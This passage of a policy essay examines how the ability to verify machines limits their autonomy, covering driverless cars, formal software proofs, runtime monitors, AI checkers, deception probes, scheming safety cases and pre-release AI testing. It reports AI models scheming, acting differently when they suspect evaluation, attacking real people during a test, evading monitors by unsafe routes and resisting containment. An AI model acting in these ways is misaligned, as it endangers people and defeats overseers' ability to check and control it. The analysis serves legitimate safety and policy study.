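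An experiment in another industry supports this worry. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. AI evaluators may care more about their reputation, but the study suggests that how evaluators are chosen and paid affects their honesty.

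The draft would also make the government prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. When evidence is scarce, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. A hundred trials without a failure, for example, cannot show whether a model fails more or less than once in 10,000 uses. Putting the burden on the government instead of the developer therefore lets such a model go on sale when it would otherwise have to wait.

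Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it its own reason to want a court involved. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

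### The case for not waiting

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model projects road deaths under different assumptions about how much people drive, how quickly they switch to driverless cars and how quickly the cars improve. Over 30 years, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives under every combination of assumptions they tried, and in some cases more than half a million. Over 15 years, it did so under nearly all of them.

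Simple arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without driverless cars. If cars that are 10% safer cover a tenth of all miles, they save 400 lives a year, so a country that waits ten years for better cars loses at most about 4,000 lives. The larger loss comes later, because drivers replace their cars slowly. By the time the technology is 90% safer in both countries, the one that waited may still have far fewer driverless cars than the one that didn't. If driverless cars' share of miles is 30 percentage points lower there, about 10,800 more people die each year.

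This reasoning holds only if the early cars keep improving after release and early crashes don't turn the public against the technology. Cruise's collapse suggests that one badly handled crash can at least ruin a company.

The argument also assumes that the regulator knows how safe the cars are. By the method in Kalra's earlier paper with Paddock, showing that a car is 10% less deadly than human drivers would take about 50 billion miles of driving, more than 180 times Waymo's driverless total. If the regulator is wrong and the cars are actually 50% deadlier, they would kill 2,000 more people a year at a tenth of all miles, while cars that were 10% safer would save 400. Over these early years alone, approval would save lives on average only if the chance of such a mistake was below one in six. Kalra and Groves therefore make a good case for accepting cars that are only slightly safer than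 people, but a weaker one for accepting them with little evidence of their safety.

### Telling a justified relaxation from an erosion

New data can justify lowering a standard of proof. An institution can also justify it when the alternative is worse, as when an aircraft has no conscious pilot. The case is much weaker if only a deadline, a contract or a rival's product has changed, because none of these makes the machine safer. Boeing's hazard rating is especially hard to justify, because the new evidence from the simulator pointed towards a stricter rating.

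A rule change just before a release may still be honest, because people often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. If a company publishes its reasons for the change, outsiders can judge whether it would have made sense without the release. It also matters who approved the change, since a company that would profit from a weaker rule is a poor judge of whether the old one was too strict.

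An institution that accepts more risk should normally collect more data, so that it can detect and reverse a bad decision. California let Waymo expand while its driverless record grew, and later barred its cars from freeways after new incidents. The cuts at the Pentagon's test office are worrying because the Pentagon wants to deploy autonomous weapons faster, but has reduced the staff who would tell Congress when the weapons do not work.

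### Who gains from strict standards

Companies that benefit from weak standards at first can lose money because of them later. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). But the threat of ruin deters a small company less than a large one. A start-up worth $50 million can lose no more than that, even if its product does $1 billion of damage. Managers may also have collected their bonuses and left before anything goes wrong.

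Insurers have more reason to demand proof, because they pay for the failures. American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment, and the organisation that grew out of it now publishes UL 4600, the safety standard for driverless cars. This pressure works only where insurers have to cover the machine, because otherwise they can exclude it from their policies.

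A company with a safer product can also gain from a standard that its rivals fail to meet. Waymo, for example, would benefit from a rule requiring 100 million documented driverless miles. Amodei (2026) describes a milder form of this competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

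Amodei also wants Congress to require outside testing and to limit how fast the most advanced models improve. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that his proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a speed limit would constrain Anthropic but also make it harder for others to overtake the company. A $10 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company with $50 million. Strict rules can therefore protect large companies even when their models are no safer. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which would reduce this advantage.

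## Can the capacity to verify grow?

An institution that lacks evidence about a machine can refuse the machine, ask for less proof, or look for easier ways to produce the evidence. During 2026, AI made mathematical proofs about software much easier to produce. It has done less to help produce the evidence that companies and regulators need about AI models themselves.

### Proofs about software

In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does exactly what its specification says for every possible input. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, according to Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*, and verifying it took 20 person-years. Verifying Amazon's authorization engine, which controls access to its cloud services, took four person-years of expert work, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026). Few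 organisations could devote that much labour to verification.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a defence against AI that can find and exploit bugs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

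The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and report any crash. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into statements to prove. Each statement is that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all, but a proof can, for example by showing that a program never reads past the end of a list on any input.

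Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, pointed out that it therefore doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense while searching for a proof. A company could let an agent write software without anyone reading the code, as long as the agent also supplied a proof that the checker accepted.

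The same approach works on other problems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September, after 11 days of work. The library proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, but Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a proof about a complete program for x86, the chip design in most PCs.

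The comparison with seL4 makes the progress look larger than it is, because the seL4 proofs establish much more. The new proofs show only that certain test programs do not crash. A library that rejected every file would meet that requirement. The new proofs also do not cover multithreaded programs, code loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware.

Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs during the project, so some of the libraries became safer as well as better understood. Others needed no changes, so the evidence about them improved while the software stayed the same. Verification can raise autonomy by itself only if this happens.

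### Why a proof is only as good as its specification

Suppose a programmer asks for software that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program could meet this specification by always returning an empty list, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof checker can't detect this omission because it isn't given the original request.

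AI models make such mistakes when they write specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example from a test in which a model had to translate a false statement into formal language: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. (The correct value is 45.) The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable.

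They also cite a study in which an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Results can be worse for plans. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark AI models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of descriptions into a formal planning language.

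Engineers have some ways to catch these errors. A failed proof may reveal a bad specification, as in a case from *KVerus* (2026) in which a human expert found and added two missing conditions. Engineers can also test a specification against the system it describes. In the October project, Claude wrote and verified an interpreter for part of the Python programming language. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest involved unusual situations the team already knew about.

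When proofs take little effort to produce, people therefore need to read the specification instead of the code, but the specification may not be much shorter. The most abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the code. For many tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint well, nobody knows how to write a complete specification.

### Limiting a machine that nobody can verify

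Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying a complex machine by letting a simpler one override it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one such design, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller normally runs the system. When a *run-time monitor* detects approaching danger, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch between controllers and usually the backup, but not the complex controller.

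Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a shuttle on a straight track. The shuttle travels at up to 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v<sup>2</sup> / 2a = 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The monitor measures the clear track ahead ten times a second. The shuttle can travel 2 metres between measurements, so the monitor leaves the network in control only if at least 42 metres are clear. The shuttle will then still have at least 40 metres at the next measurement, which is enough to stop. If less than 42 metres are clear, the monitor applies the brakes immediately. The shuttle never hits a stationary obstacle, however badly the network behaves. (A real system would need a longer distance, because brakes take time to act.)

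The US Air Force uses this idea in its F-16 fighters. A system called Auto GCAS predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and if the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In this case the unverified controller is the pilot. The method works well here because the ground does not move, digital maps show where it is, and everyone agrees that hitting it is unsafe.

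Sometimes the backup is also too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that handles this by checking a complete escape plan before each new command. If the plan is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the plan. If not, it follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety guarantee still depends on correctly predicting how the aircraft will move.

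Roads are harder than fixed tracks. A child can step out 10 metres in front of a car, and no monitor can stop the car in time unless the car always drives very slowly. Engineers therefore have to decide which sudden movements the car must handle. The monitor also depends on its sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites the investigation of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. A monitor that relied on the same software could have made the same mistake.

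AI agents are harder still, because an action's danger often depends on the actions before and after it. A rule that blocks payments above $1,000 doesn't stop 50 payments of $900. An engineer can add a daily limit, but only after thinking of the problem. There may also be no safe backup action. A shuttle can stop, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable.

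A review by Dantas and colleagues found that run-time monitoring is the most developed way of controlling agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In a study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This result comes from a single study, and the review gives most of its main findings the lowest certainty rating.

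### AI systems that check other AI systems

AI can also do checks that fixed rules can't. An AI classifier has already stopped a far greater number of dangerous commands than human users did. The 6,000 expert checks in the earlier example cost $120,000, while the same number of AI checks would cost $600 at 10 cents each. Even if the AI missed half of all failures at random, the company could compensate by running 12,000 trials, which would cost $1,200 to check.

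Extra trials do not help if the checker always misses the same kind of failure. This is more likely when the checker resembles the machine it checks. Britto (2026), in *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, warns that if one family of models writes the code, the specification and the tests, all three may repeat the same misunderstanding. Britto offers no measurements, but Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A company therefore gains less than it might expect by buying its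 checker from another supplier.

Changing what a checker sees can make it more accurate. Amster and colleagues asked an AI judge whether specifications written in Dafny, a programming language for verified software, matched requests in plain English. The judge rejected 20% of the correct specifications and missed a quarter of the mismatches that the researchers had created by putting an error in the request. They suggest that seeing the request first makes a judge too ready to find a match. So they had one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and another compare the two English texts. The average of the success rates on matching and mismatched pairs rose from 84% to 93%. Giving a single judge better instructions raised the average to 89%, about half of that gain.

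Before a company can rely on an AI checker, it also has to know how often the checker misses failures. It could plant 100 known errors and count how many the checker finds. But engineers can plant only errors they have thought of, so the test is a poor measure of the blind spots that the checker shares with the system it checks.

Companies commonly use one advanced model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, as the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

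### What tests can show about an advanced model

A single successful attempt shows that a model can do something dangerous. Tests cannot show as directly that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that recent laws and policies nevertheless assume that somebody can verify such claims. It examines seven of them closely, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and finds that each calls for something that outside evaluators cannot check. It rates the mismatch as worst in California. These ratings depend on the paper's own reading of each text. Companies can also often comply by supplying documents, even if nobody can check the claims in them.

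The paper recommends giving evaluators access to the inside of the model. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. In experiments that the paper cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would produce about 10,000 false alarms and fewer than 100 real detections. Investigators could still use probes to decide where to look, but the paper accepts that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

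Google DeepMind has tried to avoid the problem by arguing about a model's abilities instead of its objectives. In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

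*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders who each spent a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. The paper praises the safety case's clear structure but finds serious gaps. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether the case covered only the model or also the tools attached to it. The case applied to use inside the company, which could mean a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

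The most serious objection is that a model might not need stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost Knight Capital, a trading firm, more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was trying to conceal anything in either case. Knight Capital is the weaker example, because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one routine change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. If a model could cause severe harm in the same way, showing that it is bad at hiding would not be enough to show that it is safe.

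The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model. Their work is good evidence that outside review finds problems, but weaker evidence about how carefully DeepMind decided.

Arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also stop working as models improve. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 such tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, only about 40 of the runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the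 rule of three, 40 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 7.5%, while 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it, and it may have similar suspicions during real work, in which case the tests could still be representative. But an evaluator who cannot rule out a change in behavior should place less weight on a clean record.

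Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model thinks it is in a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated replays the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure anyway, since a model can be wrong about whether the situation is real.

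### Who does the checking

Few organisations can test the most advanced models before release. *Behavioural Assurance* names four that do so under voluntary agreements with AI companies: AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. The United States also has a government centre, CAISI, which replaced its AI Safety Institute in 2025. These are not the only evaluators, but there are so few that a problem at one of them matters. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its July incident and could not resume most of its work until around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now restricts internet access more tightly, which makes the tests safer but may make them less like a real attack.

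What evaluators can conclude depends on what companies let them see.

| Access | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers and actions | Whether it can do certain things, and how often it fails in tests |
| Documents | Company records and test reports | Whether the company followed its own procedures |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as activity in parts of the network | Some signs of deception, with the help of probes |
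| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | More of the model's internal workings, as far as current methods allow |

Outside evaluators usually have only behavioural access, according to *Behavioural Assurance*. Companies have reasons to limit access further, since anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. An evaluator could work on the company's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft but leave the evaluator more dependent on the company.

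Illinois will soon increase the demand for auditors. SB 315, a state law signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. With annual audits, however, a model could be released and superseded between one audit and the next. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, four months after AISI tested Mythos 5.

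The DeepMind review gives a rough idea of how many people such work requires. If ten companies each produced four safety cases a year, and each case took four person-months to review, 13 full-time reviewers would be enough. But the DeepMind reviewers ran no tests of their own and saw no confidential records. Audits ten times as thorough would need more than 130 people who understand both AI and safety engineering, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

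There is no agreed professional qualification for auditing frontier AI models, so the number of available auditors depends partly on whom regulators accept. A lenient rule would let large accounting and consulting firms supply hundreds of people quickly. They could check a company's documents to see whether it had kept its promises, but without technical skills and access to the models, they would discover little new about how the models behave.

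## What does this mean for the pace of AI deployment?

Auditors are scarce, and the models they have to check are improving quickly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

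Measuring AI capabilities is getting harder. To rate a task, METR needs to know how long it takes a skilled person. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If the tasks were ten times as long, it would cost more than $10 million. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

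The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours.

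A company deciding what to delegate also needs models to succeed more than half the time on its own untidy work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for comparable models. His numbers imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. The ratios are rough because he estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks. For work like this, deployment may be slow simply because the models are not yet good enough.

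### If checking falls behind

A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/3.6</sup>, or about ten, in a year. Suppose a company has just enough capacity to check everything its AI agents produce. If their output grew tenfold in a year while that capacity doubled, the company could check a fifth of the output at the end of the year. After another such year it could check 4%.

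METR measures the length of tasks, so its figures do not show that output is growing this fast. A model that can finish a 20-hour task might produce one long program instead of ten short ones, and an automatic test might check the long program just as quickly.

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring output. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who read every line in 2024, and reads no faster now, could now read about 2% of the code. The company therefore has to rely on automatic tests, AI reviewers and checks of samples, or leave code unchecked.

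### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually even if the models improve quickly. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes four steps. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety keeps diffusion slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

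One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew. A more powerful model could have used the same clue, and only a test in real use would have exposed the mistake.

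According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that people can get access to a tool instantly and still take a long time to build it into their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay plays down how large AI's effects will be.

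Airliners fit this view well, and so do driverless taxis, which took about six years to spread from Phoenix to ten US cities. Catalini, Hui and Wu hold the opposite view, that competing firms deploy machines without checking their work. AI-written code fits their view, as do the AI customer-service agents that companies deployed and later had to withdraw. Neither use needed approval from outside the company.

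The slow view is weakest where nobody can tell how high the stakes are when a system is adopted. A programmer may let an agent write a small library for reading image files because it seems harmless. If a hospital later installs a scanner that uses the library, it will be relying on unverified code, even if it was cautious about adopting the scanner.

### Use inside AI companies

Outside approval usually applies when a company sells or releases something. An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, but an AI company generally doesn't need permission to use a new model internally. By the time an outside evaluator is asked to assess the model for release, the company may already have been using it to write code and run experiments for weeks.

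Anthropic's use of its own models has grown quickly. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the same filing. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain.

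This is partly because programmers can test code and restore an old version, and because Anthropic itself bears the consequences of most ordinary bugs. Research is harder to check. If a model that helps to train its successor makes a subtle mistake, or alters the training on purpose, people may not notice until the successor is in use.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more internal information than in an ordinary evaluation and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's central estimate largely on trust. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimate as Anthropic making progress at about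 twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

Mills (2026), in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. They also said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. The article cannot show how common these views are, because its sources are anonymous and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

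If a very capable model escapes control in a test, that is evidence that the model is dangerous. More testing would not justify releasing it, and its developer would have to change the model or its safeguards first. Holding back such a model is therefore not a clear example of limited verification slowing deployment, although it can look like one because nobody can show that the model is safe.

Some staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would stop outsiders from misusing them, but the models would still act inside the company. Mills notes that an unreleased model was behind the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company's pause on general releases, announced six days after the article, does not by itself restrict what the models do in-house.

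### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It has the National Security Agency lead a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The developer of a model above a certain threshold, called a "covered frontier model", may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

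Before signing the order, Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the government had also considered a 90-day review period. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90, so the longer wait would put a developer with close rivals at a much greater disadvantage.

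The voluntary system soon looked less optional. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

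Two earlier commentaries criticised the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, wanted its testing scheme to be mandatory, while Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The June withdrawal partly bears out both concerns. The government could stop a release after all, but a developer had no published standard of proof to meet.

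It is unclear whether a shortage of testing capacity affected the timing. Agencies may have had few testers ready, because the withdrawal came only ten days after the order told them to set up the process. But the models were back after 19 days, well within the 30 that the order allows for a review. The models may have been safe enough already but lacked the test results to show it, Anthropic may have had to strengthen its safeguards first, or the two sides may have negotiated a settlement. The public dates fit all three explanations.

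Testing capacity would matter more if the government had to establish that a model was reliable. The current process measures dangerous abilities, and a single successful attack can demonstrate one. If 20 reviewers spent the 22 working days in a 30-day window checking an agent's work, they would have 3,520 hours. At two hours per task, they could check 1,760 tasks, and if they found no failures, the rule of three would let them rule out failure rates above about 1 in 590. If the tasks were longer and each check took 20 hours, the same team could rule out only rates above about 1 in 59. A fixed review period may therefore provide weaker evidence as time horizons grow.

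Outside evaluators who work with the companies voluntarily have less influence over timing. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. On 9 November it published a summary, which Anthropic had been able to review and edit. The evaluation informed Anthropic and the public about the model, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval to release it.

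### Where deployment should be fast

If verification limits autonomy, AI should spread fastest where people can easily detect mistakes and undo them. Elsewhere, we would expect a larger deployment overhang, where models do less by themselves than they safely could, or disputes about whether the evidence is good enough.

| Use | When a mistake shows | Can people undo it? | Expected pace |
|---|---|---|---|
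| Code with good tests | Within seconds | Usually, with one command | Fast |
| Answering customers | Within days, through complaints | Often, but not a leak of private data | Fast, with some withdrawals |
| Driverless taxis | Usually at once | Not deaths or serious injuries | City by city |
| Medical treatment | After days or months | Sometimes | Slow, with a doctor's approval |
| AI research inside AI companies | Perhaps only in the next model | Uncertain | Slow |

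The last row does not match what has happened at Anthropic, where Claude's share of the research grew quickly. This makes internal use the clearest current exception to the pattern. Catalini, Hui and Wu's theory would predict an exception here, because competition is strong and there is no outside approval.

The first row is weaker support than it appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, so models may be spreading through software partly because they are better at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives an example of weaker performance elsewhere, reporting that METR's staff did not consider any evaluation designed by an AI model useful.

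A fairer test would compare tasks that models do equally well but that differ in how easily people can check them. A hospital might find that a model is as accurate at choosing antibiotics as at coding bills for insurers. If the ability to check work limits autonomy, the model will get authority over the bills first, because a clerk can check a bill against the patient's record and correct it. That claim would be wrong if hospitals, banks and law firms commonly let agents take irreversible decisions alone as soon as the models became capable, without better evidence and while bearing the losses from failures themselves. In Anthropic's early-2026 sample, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a steep rise in that share without better checks would be an early sign that the claim is wrong.

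The thesis would also be in doubt if checking became much cheaper but machines were given no more autonomy. Suppose hospitals could reliably confirm a model's prescriptions for a few cents each, the model performed well, and insurers agreed to cover it. If doctors still had to approve every prescription five years later, something other than verification would be limiting the model's autonomy.
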